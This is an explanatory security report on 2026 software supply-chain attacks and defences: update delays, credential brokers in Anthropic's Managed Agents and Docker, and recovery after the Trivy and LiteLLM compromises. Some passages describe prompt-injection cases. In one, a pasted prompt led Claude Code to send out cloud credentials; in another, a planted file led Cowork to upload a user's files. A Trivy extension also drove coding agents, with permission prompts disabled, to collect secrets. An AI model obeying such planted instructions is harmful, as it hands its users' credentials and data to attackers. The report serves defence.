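An attack on TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, showed the limits of both measures. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. TanStack used trusted publishing, and all its maintainers had two-factor login, but the attackers ran their code inside the build job that npm trusted. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The provenance records correctly identified the job that built the packages, but, as AppSec Santa (2026) points out, such records cannot show whether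 that job ran malicious code.

npm has since added a step that a build job cannot complete alone. Under staged publishing, which it introduced in May 2026, the job can submit a version, but a maintainer has to log in with a second factor to release it. InfoQ (2026) reports that a project can restrict its trusted job to submitting. An attacker would then have to take over the build and also get past the maintainer. A maintainer who approves releases without looking at them could still let malware through, and the feature is optional.

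Other recent changes make it harder to take over an account or spread a worm. GitHub, which owns npm, now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. Version 12 of npm's installer blocks installation scripts unless the user approves them, which removes the easiest way for a worm to start. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) also announced that, from August, tokens that skip two-factor login could no longer change account settings or package maintainers.

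### Updating at once or waiting

Users can protect themselves from a malicious release by delaying updates so that others have time to find it first. Since February 2026, npm has offered a setting that blocks versions below a chosen age (Socket, 2026). Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's packages up to date, has by default waited until a version is three days old before proposing it. Koi recommends a delay of 48 to 72 hours for browser extensions, though it sells software that enforces such delays.

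Waiting to update leaves known flaws open for longer. Once a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and everyone who has not updated is exposed. Dependabot therefore proposes security fixes immediately.

The right length for a wait depends on how quickly someone notices an attack. The times below come from cases described earlier and from two others: Bitwarden's command-line password tool and the security company Cyberhaven's browser extension, which attackers replaced at Christmas 2024.

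| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | 24-hour wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack packages | Discovered within 20 minutes | Enough | Enough |
| Bitwarden command-line package | Removed after 93 minutes | Enough | Enough |
| Two PyPI packages by the Paperclip attacker | Discovered within two hours | Enough | Enough |
| Altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | Removed after about 11 hours | Enough, if the wait restarts when a file changes | The same |
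| Cyberhaven extension | Discovered within 24 hours | Too close to call | Enough |
| Trust Wallet extension | Discovered within 24 hours | Too close to call | Enough |
| postmark-mcp | Removed within about ten days | Probably too short | Unclear |
| Paperclip look-alike skills | Discovered after about 21 days | Too short | Too short |
| JetBrains plugins | Discovered after about a week to more than seven months | Too short | Too short for most |

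A one-day wait would have avoided most of the attacks on packages, because several companies scan npm and PyPI constantly. TanStack's malicious versions stayed on npm for up to four and a half hours after the first one appeared. A one-week wait would have made a clear difference for the two browser extensions. Neither wait would have helped much with the skills or most of the JetBrains plugins, which nobody was examining as closely. The table leaves out undiscovered attacks, so it probably makes waiting look better than it is.

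The Trust Wallet case shows why a one-day wait is risky. A 24-hour wait on version 2.68 would have ended at 12:32 UTC on 25 December. If the clean version was not yet in the store, the user's browser would have installed the malicious one, and the same rule would have delayed the fix for another day. With Koi's 48-hour wait, the danger would have passed only about an hour and a half before the wait ended.

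Waiting to install updates also does not help when the change comes without a new release. AIR altered a web page, and the Deadbugz server altered its own tool descriptions.

### If everybody waits

A common objection is that waiting to update protects users only because others update sooner. If every user waited a week, the malware would sit unused for that week and then reach everyone at once.

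But scanners and researchers also discover attacks, and they download new packages immediately, whatever ordinary users do. According to TanStack, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity found the malicious versions within 20 minutes. He noticed an odd dependency in the packages, which he could have seen even if nobody had installed them. In a discussion that InfoQ (2026) summarises, one programmer defends waiting because it gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on how well an attacker hides the code. Another calls it the "lowest tech solution" and thinks GitHub should catch the malware itself.

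The objection to delaying updates is stronger for Trust Wallet. Google's review had passed version 2.68, and the public warnings came after people lost money. If all of the extension's users had waited a week, there would have been no stolen funds to investigate, and a million people might then have received the update on the same day. Koi later found the theft by comparing the code with the previous version. A researcher could have done that without any victims, but nobody had a particular reason to look before Christmas.

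Publishers can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a small share of users first and then to the rest over several days. The first users are still exposed, but there are far fewer of them than when everyone updates at once. An attacker can keep the malicious code inactive until the release is complete, just as some malicious skills already stay inactive during scans. Waiting therefore helps most when someone reads the code of new versions, and least when user complaints are the only check.

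### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Where automatic updates suit a product, the manufacturer must turn on automatic security updates by default, give users an easy way to opt out, tell them about available updates and let them postpone one temporarily. Manufacturers must distribute fixes securely and without delay, and separately from new features where technically feasible.

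The law as adopted applies these requirements from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. According to the law's preamble, the rule on automatic updates does not cover components intended mainly for use in other products, which would exclude many npm packages. The rule would probably cover a wallet extension offered to consumers as part of a business.

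The law allows waiting periods. A user may postpone an update, and a manufacturer that separates fixes from features can deliver the fixes immediately and the features later. But an attacker with a stolen publishing credential could label a malicious version as a security fix to avoid the wait. Dependabot checks GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities instead of relying on the publisher's label, and an attacker cannot change that database with a publishing token alone.

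## Credential brokers: letting code use a key without reading it

Pins, signatures and waiting periods are used to keep malicious code off a machine. A credential broker is meant to protect keys when those measures fail. The broker, not the skill, adds the key to the skill's requests, so a malicious skill has no key to steal.

Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such design, which it uses in Managed Agents, a service where Claude works through long tasks on Anthropic's servers.

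### Why Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company first ran each agent in a single container, an isolated environment with its own files. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the user's credentials, so a planted instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker who got them could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

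Anthropic considered giving the container weaker tokens. That would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with one, and the guess would have become less reliable as the models improved. The company instead decided that code in the sandbox should not be able to reach the tokens.

An internal test shows why Anthropic did not want to rely on the model's judgment. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The test used one well-written prompt, so 96% is not a general failure rate. But a better model might well have obeyed too, because the instructions came from the user and gave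 the model little reason to be suspicious.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the developer in the weather example moves her skill to Managed Agents. Going by Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a request would work like this:

1. The developer stores her weather key in a vault. She gives the name of the environment variable that the skill expects, lists the weather service as the only permitted destination, and limits the key to request headers, where most services look for it. Anthropic's API accepts the key but never returns it.
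2. When a session starts, the environment variable in the sandbox contains a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key.
3. The skill's script reads the variable as usual and sends a request with the placeholder in the header.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, the broker checks where it is going and which part of it contains the placeholder. If both are permitted, the broker swaps in the real key.
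5. The weather service receives a normal request with a valid key, and its forecast goes back to the script.

If a malicious update made the script send the variable to an attacker's server, the attacker would receive only the placeholder. The most common mistake in Chen and colleagues' study, a forgotten line that prints the key, would also expose only the placeholder.

The method is easy to adopt because the skill's author does not have to change anything. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists command-line tools from Notion, Sentry and other companies that already work with placeholders.

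Replacing a key is also easier, because the developer changes it once in the vault. According to the announcement, running sessions will use the new key on their next call, but the documentation mentions periodic checks, so there may be a short delay.

### Settings that can undo the protection

Anthropic lets developers leave a key's destinations unrestricted when they cannot list in advance the servers a program will contact, but strongly advises against this when they can. Without a list, the broker would put the real key into a request to any server, including an attacker's.

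Anthropic warns that substituting a key in the body of a request is riskier than in the header, because agents often assemble the body from whatever content they are working with. Suppose a developer stores a key for Notion, a note-taking service, and permits substitution in the body. A malicious skill could write the placeholder into a new page, and the broker would replace it with the real key on the way out. The skill could then read the key from the page, because the broker changes only outgoing requests. Limiting substitution to headers prevents this, but the default allows it in both headers and body.

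Some programs cannot use a placeholder. A program that checks its key's format at startup may reject the placeholder. A program that uses its key to compute a signature, as Amazon's cloud requires, will compute the wrong signature from a placeholder. If the developer's company uses Amazon's cloud, the vault's placeholders cannot protect her Amazon key, the most valuable credential on her laptop.

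Other programs exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. The service returns the token in its reply, where code in the sandbox can read it. Anthropic recommends making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

### Checking the action as well as the destination

The vault's placeholders restrict where a key can go, but the broker does not check what action a request would perform. Anthropic built a stricter broker for Claude Code on the web, which runs coding sessions on Anthropic's servers. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how that broker handles Git.

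Inside the sandbox, Git has only a limited credential for contacting the broker. When Claude tries to push changes to GitHub, Anthropic's broker verifies this credential and inspects the request, including which repository it is for and whether it changes only the branch set for the session. The broker then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

For Managed Agents, Anthropic describes a looser arrangement for Git. It uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then wires the token "into the local git remote" so that Git can push and pull without the agent handling it. Git normally keeps a remote's settings in a file that any code in the sandbox can read. Unless that file is protected, this arrangement seems to fall short of Anthropic's stated aim of keeping tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

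MCP tools have their own broker, a proxy program that relays requests. Claude calls a tool through the proxy and includes a token for the current session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in the vault and then calls the outside service.

### Docker's version

Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, uses a similar design for agents on a user's own computer. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the real key stays on the host, meaning the computer outside the sandbox. The environment variable inside the sandbox contains a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", so that programs that require a value will start.

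Anthropic's broker looks for its placeholder and replaces it with the key, while Docker's proxy writes the whole header whenever a request matches a known service. Docker's approach avoids the problem with request bodies, because the proxy puts the key only where the service expects it. But the proxy authenticates requests to the service from any program in the sandbox, whether or not the program sent the placeholder.

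Docker calls the package that sets up the agent a kit. The user supplies the key, and the kit declares which requests should receive it. The user therefore has to trust the kit's author to name the right address, much as JetBrains users would have had to trust a plugin's list of destinations.

| Broker | What code in the sandbox holds | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vault, for environment variables | A placeholder | The destination, and whether the placeholder is in the header or the body |
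| Anthropic's vault, for MCP tools | No service credential | The session, and the address of the MCP server |
| Claude Code on the web, for Git | A limited credential for the broker | That credential, the repository and the branch |
| Docker's sandbox | A stand-in value | Whether the request matches a declared service |

Docker tells users to rely on the proxy only for encrypted connections. To add a key to an encrypted request, a broker has to decrypt the request and then re-encrypt it, so the broker can read everything that passes between the code and the service.

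Both designs depend on the sandbox. If the developer ran a broker on her laptop and let the weather skill run with all her permissions, the skill could look for the broker's stored keys. Anthropic therefore advises companies that host their own agents to run the proxy outside the agent's environment.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

Other methods leave the credential with the code but limit what a thief can do with it. The simplest is to restrict the credential to certain operations or network addresses, or to cap its spending or lifetime. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, combines this with brokering. It keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the agent's virtual machine a narrower token for one session. Revoking that token does not affect the user's login.

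A service can also require proof that whoever presents a token is its rightful holder. RFC 9449, published in 2023, specifies one way to do this, called DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"). The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the service that issues the token ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the request's address and type, the time and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the signature and confirms that the public key is the one tied to the token.

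Someone who finds a DPoP token in a log cannot use it without the private key. But malicious code on the laptop may be able to copy both, since programs often store them close together. The signed statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, so the server cannot use it to detect changes to the body.

Keeping the private key in hardware prevents a thief from copying it. Many laptops have a security chip that creates a key, signs with it on request and offers no way to export it. USB security keys do the same for SSH logins. The thief then needs continued access to the machine, but malicious code already running there can request signatures from the chip, much as the attacker at Red Hat apparently did in 2008. Some security keys require a touch for each signature, which stops code from using them while the owner is away, but the owner usually can't see what she is approving.

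| Protection | What a thief can do with a copy | What malicious code can do while it stays on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Read the data it opens | The same |
| Spending limit | Spend up to the limit | The same |
| Short lifetime | Use it until it expires | Use it, and take the next one |
| DPoP token | Nothing, without the private key | Use it, and perhaps copy the private key too |
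| Key in hardware | There is no copy | Ask for signatures, unless each needs a touch |
| Key held by a broker | There is no copy | Make any request that the broker allows |

### A hypothetical example: $1,000 a month or $5 a day

Suppose the developer installs an AI assistant plugin that turns out to be malicious, and she removes it after three days. The plugin might have copied her API key, which has a spending limit of $1,000 a month, or a broker might have held the key and allowed the plugin to spend $5 a day.

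The thief with the copied key can spend $1,000. Removing the plugin doesn't stop this, because the thief no longer needs it. If the theft happens on the last day of a month, the thief can spend $1,000 that day and another $1,000 the next. With the broker, the plugin can waste 3 × $5 = $15, and its access ends when she removes it. If the limit resets at midnight and the three days span four dates, the plugin can waste $20.

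Most of the difference between $1,000 and $15 comes from the lower limit, as the other two combinations show. The table assumes that a stolen key keeps working for 30 days within one billing month and that the service enforces its limits exactly.

| | Limit of $1,000 a month | Limit of $5 a day |
|---|---|---|
| The thief has a copy, and nobody revokes the key for 30 days | $1,000 | $150 |
| A broker holds the key, and the developer removes the plugin after three days | $1,000 | $15 |

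A daily limit alone cuts the loss from $1,000 to $150, and adding a broker cuts it to $15. A broker alone may save nothing, because the plugin could spend the whole monthly allowance in three days. With both in place, the developer only has to remove the plugin on the third day. To get the same result without a broker, she would have to realise that the plugin had copied the key and revoke it that day.

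With a limit this low, the broker will also cut her off if her own work needs $12 on a busy afternoon. The calculation counts only money, and misuse of a key that opens customer records can do far more harm in three days than a $15 loss.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the remaining danger in a 1988 article called "The Confused Deputy". A company that rented out time on its computers let customers use its compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file for its debugging information. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

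A credential broker similarly has access that the plugin lacks and uses it at the plugin's request. If the weather skill became malicious, the broker would keep attaching the key to the skill's requests, and it could not distinguish the ones the developer wanted from the rest.

A broker that checked only destinations would not have stopped postmark-mcp from secretly copying emails, because the copies went through Postmark itself. It would have needed a rule about recipients. Anthropic's Git broker has a similar kind of rule, which lets a session push only to its own branch. Malicious code in the session can still push a harmful change there, but someone may notice it before merging it into the main project.

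Code also receives the data that a brokered request returns. A skill allowed to search a company's Notion pages can read every page the key gives access to, and the broker doesn't stop it from sending those pages elsewhere. Preventing that requires network restrictions, which attackers can sometimes get around by using a permitted service.

An outside researcher showed Anthropic how this could happen in Claude Cowork. The agent ran in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's API, which the agent needed to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The software that checked connections allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

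The attacker supplied a credential rather than stealing one. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the machine's own session token. Anthropic concludes that approving a domain means approving every function that anyone can reach there.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. If the customer had needed to give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, the billing file would have been safe, because the customer had no ticket for it. A broker can approximate this by giving each plugin its own narrow permission, such as reading one Notion folder, but it must be able to identify which plugin is making a request. Anthropic's proxy for MCP tools identifies the session, which would not distinguish between two skills in the same session. When several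 agents share a session, the vault's credentials apply to all of them.

### When the broker is the malicious code

The main objection to brokers is that they gather many secrets in one place and are themselves installed code. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies run between their own software and AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, shows why this objection is serious. It holds the providers' keys, keeps logs and enforces budgets, so it is an obvious choice for setting a limit like $5 a day. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that a company's most valuable AI keys are in the gateway for this reason.

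On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. A gateway like LiteLLM often receives its provider keys through environment variables, so the malware could have taken those keys too.

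Accounts differ on what triggered the malware. LiteLLM found it in the file that runs the gateway and, in version 1.82.8, also in a type of file that Python can run whenever it starts. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the malware ran when a program loaded any part of the package. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or run an affected version to replace every credential on the machine.

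People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it had pinned dependencies and didn't use the malicious packages, which the attackers had uploaded straight to PyPI. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without pinning its version. Some didn't know they had installed it, because it came as a dependency of another package.

The attackers could publish because LiteLLM did not protect its own keys the way its gateway protects other people's. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the project kept its publishing credentials in environment variables on a build system where all steps shared one environment. A compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran as one of those steps, could read the credentials.

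### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this to a master key, which gives administrator rights over a LiteLLM gateway. The key had been in a public repository since May. The attackers used it to steal three GitHub tokens, then used those tokens to publish the release. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that nobody had revoked the key.

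LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature was no protection. Using the official Docker image no longer helped either, because "latest" and other Docker labels that move to new versions pointed to malicious images for a time. The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and earlier versions were safe, so a company that had pinned an earlier version and waited a day before updating would have avoided the attack.

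Cornelißen reports that the October malware went further than the March version by also taking provider keys from the gateway's database. Critics of brokers fear this outcome, in which one bad update exposes the keys of everyone who relies on the gateway.

Ordinary bugs can expose a gateway's secrets too. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that one of its logging features could record request headers in full, including API keys. Administrators could see the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them too. LiteLLM has also fixed a flaw that let attackers inject database commands through the code that checks API keys.

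### Isolation and a small broker

Defenders of brokers can answer that an ordinary laptop already has its secrets in one place, where every program the user runs can read them. If the developer has 60 skills and plugins, any of them could take her keys. With a broker and a sandbox, she has to trust only one program with them. This reply works well for a personal broker like Docker's but is weaker for a shared gateway, which brings together keys that used to be on many people's machines.

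Isolation can also limit what a malicious broker does. A broker needs to contact only the services whose keys it holds. In both attacks, a firewall outside LiteLLM that blocked all other addresses would have stopped the malware from sending the stolen credentials directly to the attackers' server. An attacker might still have sent them out through a permitted service, as in the Cowork case, but that takes more planning.

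A large broker is also harder to review. LiteLLM connects to more than a hundred models and includes user accounts, spending reports, logging and a gateway for MCP tools. Each feature adds code and often more dependencies. The project also releases often: a list of versions it checked after the March attack has 20 PyPI releases between 1.78.0 and 1.82.6. A company would struggle to read every change at that pace. A broker that only matches destinations and swaps placeholders would need few updates, so its users could pin it and review each new version.

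A small broker still has to be well made, and Anthropic's experience shows the risk of writing one from scratch. In Claude Cowork, the established virtual-machine software stayed secure, but the connection filter Anthropic wrote itself let the files out. Anthropic concludes that the weakest part of a system is usually the part its owner built. A company would therefore do better to choose a small broker that many others already use and test than a gateway full of features or a proxy of its own.

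## The Trivy compromise of March 2026: replacing credentials after exposure

Attackers used stolen credentials to publish the altered copy of Trivy that exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Trivy is a free tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in automated build jobs, where it can often read the secrets those jobs use. Attackers broke into its GitHub repository at the end of February 2026, and Aqua Security, the company that develops Trivy, replaced credentials in response. On 19 March, attackers still had enough access to publish versions of Trivy that stole credentials from the people who ran it.

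### The first breach

*Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes how an account that called itself an autonomous security research agent proposed a change to Trivy's code on 28 February. One of Trivy's build jobs automatically checked such proposals. According to a comment in its settings, the job never executed the proposed code, but it did run one part. The job also had access to a token that could change repositories across Aqua's GitHub organisation.

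The token belonged to aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automation. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that at least 33 build jobs relied on it. In under 45 minutes, the attacker made the Trivy repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious Trivy extension for code editors. The extension started any AI coding agents it found on a developer's machine, with their permission prompts turned off, and instructed them to collect credentials.

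It is unclear how many people had the stolen secrets. According to Proulx, one account stole them on 27 February and another, hackerbot-claw, tested them a day later. One person may have run both accounts. If not, banning one account did nothing about the copies held by the person running the other.

### What Aqua replaced, and what happened next

Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected this. A scheduled job in another Aqua repository failed six times in a row from 28 February and worked again at 18:06 UTC on 1 March. This would fit Aqua having cancelled the old token early on 28 February and given the job a new one about 36 hours later. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March, and two days later Cohen listed Trivy as "fully remediated".

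The second attack began at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March. Attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and altered two add-ons that install and run Trivy in GitHub's build jobs. The labels for the add-ons' older versions could be moved, and the attackers pointed nearly all of these labels at malicious code. A project that had used the same version for years could therefore receive malware without changing anything. The altered code collected credentials, encrypted them and sent them away. In the add-ons, it then ran the normal scan, so the build job appeared to work.

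Aqua removed the malicious release after about three hours, but one of the add-ons remained dangerous for about twelve hours. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The release job on 19 March had access to Aqua's Docker Hub credentials, so the attackers may have copied them then, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

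### Did an old credential survive, or did attackers copy a new one?

Aqua has given two explanations for the second breach. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (Aqua Security, 2026) says that the replacement of credentials "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept access through "still-valid credentials". The maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), emphasizes instead that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at the same time, and that the attackers could have used one that still worked to copy new ones over the next few days.

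Suppose a company has two tokens, A and B, and an attacker has copied both. The company replaces A on Monday. The attacker uses B to run a build job that can read the new A, and copies it. On Tuesday the company replaces B. It has now replaced both tokens, but the attacker still has a working copy of the new A.

The advisory calls the replacement "not atomic". In computing, an atomic change happens all at once or not at all. *Widely used Trivy scanner compromised in ongoing supply chain attack* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that Aqua did not remove credentials thoroughly. That is a separate mistake, since a company can replace every credential and still do it too slowly.

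The public evidence shows that the attackers had working access after Aqua's incomplete replacement of credentials. It does not show whether they used an old credential that Aqua had missed or a new one that they had copied. Aqua's phrase "still-valid credentials" fits both possibilities. The advisory says only that the attackers "could have" copied new secrets, and Snyk quotes the Trivy team as saying they "may have been privy to refreshed tokens". Proulx's correction makes it unlikely that Aqua forgot to replace the main token.

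GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most* (2026) and Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* also report that the credentials were not all replaced, but both seem to rely on Aqua's findings, so they add little evidence on this point. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

The date the attackers regained access is also uncertain. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) points to a suspicious commit under aqua-bot's name dated 16 March, three days before the attack. The commit is weak evidence because the attackers forged names and dates on other commits.

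### Why deleting the plugin does not cancel the key

An API key works as long as the service that issued it has it recorded as valid. Uninstalling a plugin or deleting a key file changes only the user's computer, so the service continues to accept the thief's copy. To stop that, the owner has to revoke the key at the service.

The way to revoke a credential depends on its type. To revoke an SSH key, the owner has to remove the matching public key from every server that accepts it. Changing a password may leave existing logins active unless the service also ends them. Rotating a credential, which means replacing it with a new one, protects the owner only if the old one is also revoked.

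A stolen key can keep working after the malware that copied it is removed, as happened at the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concludes with high confidence that attackers stole one of the Commission's Amazon cloud keys through Trivy on 19 March. Aqua removed the last malicious component of that day's attack the next morning. The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March and secured the key on 25 March, about six days after the theft. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service.

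### An order for recovery

These cases suggest an order for recovering after malicious code may have read credentials. For the developer in the weather example, it would look like this:

1. **Stop the code.** She turns off the skill and any automated job that runs it, so that it cannot copy the replacement credentials.
2. **Isolate the machine.** She disconnects the laptop from the network. On developers' computers, the malicious Trivy release installed a second program that started by itself and checked regularly for something new to download. Removing Trivy would have left that program running.
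3. **List every credential the code could read.** The list goes well beyond the weather key. On 20 March, Proulx found that Aqua had not replaced a signing key it had used since 2019, although the malicious release job could have copied it.
4. **Revoke each one at its issuer.** She starts with credentials that can create or read others, such as the cloud key.
5. **Issue new ones from a clean machine.** If she does this on the infected laptop, the malware may copy them immediately.
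6. **Look for anything created with the old credentials.** The Commission's attackers used the stolen key to add a new access key to an existing user. Revoking only the first key would have left the second one working.
7. **Read the usage logs.** She looks for connections from unfamiliar networks, requests that list users or secrets, and large downloads.

If an account can create credentials, the developer should check it for unknown keys before she issues new ones, because an attacker who holds one might be able to read the replacements. She should also save the logs early, because attackers using the stolen secrets deleted the logs of malicious build jobs, according to *Tracking TeamPCP* by the security company Wiz. Wiz adds that some useful records, including cloud storage logs and the network addresses in GitHub's audit log, are off by default.

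After a breach, the order of steps also differs from routine replacement. To avoid an outage, an administrator normally issues a new key, moves every program to it and then revokes the old one. During a breach, the period when both keys work gives the attacker time to use the old key and perhaps to copy the new one. Revoking the old key first eliminates that period but breaks whatever still depends on that key.

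Checkmarx, another security company, also had trouble removing these attackers. McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, traces the company's first breach, on 23 March, to credentials that the attackers took through Trivy. Attackers compromised its products again on 22 April and 9 May, which McCarthy attributes to the company not having replaced all of its credentials.

Aqua eventually replaced all the credentials. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) writes on behalf of the maintainers that all previously issued credentials are now invalid, and apologises for how the project protected its releases and responded to the attack.

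### How long a stolen credential stays useful

A stolen credential stops working when it expires or when its owner revokes it, whichever comes first:

exposure time = min(*L*, *D* + *R*)

Here *L* is the credential's remaining lifetime when it is stolen, *D* is the time from theft to discovery, and *R* is the time from discovery to revocation. The Commission's key did not expire before it was revoked. *D* was about five days and *R* about one, so the exposure time was about six days.

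The altered Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Suppose malicious code copies a credential on the first day of a compromise that long, and the owner discovers the theft on day 22 and revokes the credential at once. A new one-hour token is exposed for one hour, while a key that never expires is exposed for the full 22 days. If the owner takes three more days to revoke the credential, the key's exposure rises to 25 days and the token's stays at one hour.

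A one-hour token loses almost all of its advantage if the malicious code stays on the machine, because the user's software has to obtain a new token every hour and the code can copy each one. Over 22 days, the code can copy 22 × 24 = 528 tokens, which together give the attacker continuous access.

| Credential | The code copies it once, on the first day | The code stays for 22 days and copies each new one |
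|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to 1 hour of access | 22 days, plus up to 1 hour |
| Key that never expires, revoked on day 22 | 22 days | 22 days |
| Key that never expires, never revoked | No end | No end |

Short-lived credentials still help after the owner removes the code, because the last stolen token expires even if nobody remembers to revoke it. If all of Aqua's credentials had expired within an hour, an overlooked one could not have worked on 19 March unless the attackers had kept some way to get new ones.

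An attacker can do serious damage in an hour. The attacker in the first Trivy breach needed less than 45 minutes. In the second, the earliest test of stolen secrets that Wiz recorded was at 18:47 UTC, about an hour after the attack began. Cohen describes another project from which hackerbot-claw stole a token that lasted roughly one hour. It is not known whether the attacker used it before it expired. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials because they limit the damage, but acknowledges that an attacker can steal one that is still valid.

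The formula covers only one credential. If an attacker uses a one-hour token to create a permanent key, the new key has its own exposure time, which continues after the token expires. A short-lived token should therefore not have permission to create longer-lived credentials unless the task it is used for requires it.

A leaked key with no expiry date can keep working for months, as LiteLLM's master key did. Such cases come to light because the key still worked, so most leaked keys probably don't last as long. Very few of the credentials that Holzbauer and colleagues found in skills still worked. But an owner who has not revoked a leaked key has little reason to assume that it has stopped working.

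### Replacing credentials without proof of theft

After many incidents, the owner knows that malicious code could read her credentials but not whether it sent them. Zenity Labs advises users of the altered Paperclip skills to replace accessible credentials "when execution cannot be ruled out". CSA Singapore, a government agency, sets a lower threshold in *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign*. If an affected version was installed or ran, it advises the organisation to treat every secret that the environment could access as exposed and replace it immediately.

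The main argument for replacing credentials after exposure is that attackers may remove the evidence of an attack, so finding none means little. The Paperclip attacker's code deleted the downloaded program after running it, and one version also hid any errors, so a user who searched her laptop a week later might have found nothing.

Trivy's malware was also hard to investigate afterward because it encrypted the stolen data. A network record could show that data had left, but not which credentials it contained. If the normal route failed, the malware could try to upload the data to a new repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Finding that repository is strong evidence of theft, but its absence is almost no evidence that the credentials are safe, because the malware didn't need to create it when the normal route worked.

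Usage logs have a similar weakness. Even if they show that nobody has used a stolen key yet, the thief can use it later or pass it on. Wiz could not rule out that the attackers had shared secrets with other groups. A different group, ShinyHunters, published the Commission's data, though it may have received the data rather than the key.

The argument against replacing every credential is that it takes a lot of work and can cause failures. A single token change seems to have stopped one of Aqua's scheduled jobs for a day and a half. A company may have the same database password in dozens of programs, some of which nobody has touched for years. More than 10,000 build workflows used one of the affected Trivy add-ons, and if every owner had replaced every credential without checking whether it had been exposed, many would have done unnecessary work. People who replace hundreds of secrets in a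 hurry may also miss some, as Aqua did.

Suppose replacing a cloud key would cost $2,000 in work and lost service, and a thief with the key could cause $100,000 of damage. Replacing the key is worthwhile if the chance that doing so prevents the damage is above 2,000 / 100,000, or 2%. If the malware probably ran, the chance is almost certainly higher than that. It would make no sense to spend $2,000 replacing a weather key that could lose its owner $20, though replacing such a key usually takes only a few minutes.

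The estimates are rough, and it is easy to underestimate the possible damage when a credential gives access to other credentials. But the calculation shows why the owner should replace a key if there is a realistic chance it was stolen and its theft could do enough harm, even without proof that it was sent.

Evidence that the malicious code never ran is a much better reason not to replace credentials. The advisory on GitHub lists the affected versions and the hours when they were available, so a company with good build records can often find out whether it ran one. Trivy 0.69.3 and earlier were safe, and so were copies that users had built from the source code. The check has to include everything that the build job downloaded. Some companies had pinned one of the add-ons to a safe commit from before April 2025, but that commit fetched the other add-on without a pin. If the job ran during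 the attack, it could still have received the malware.
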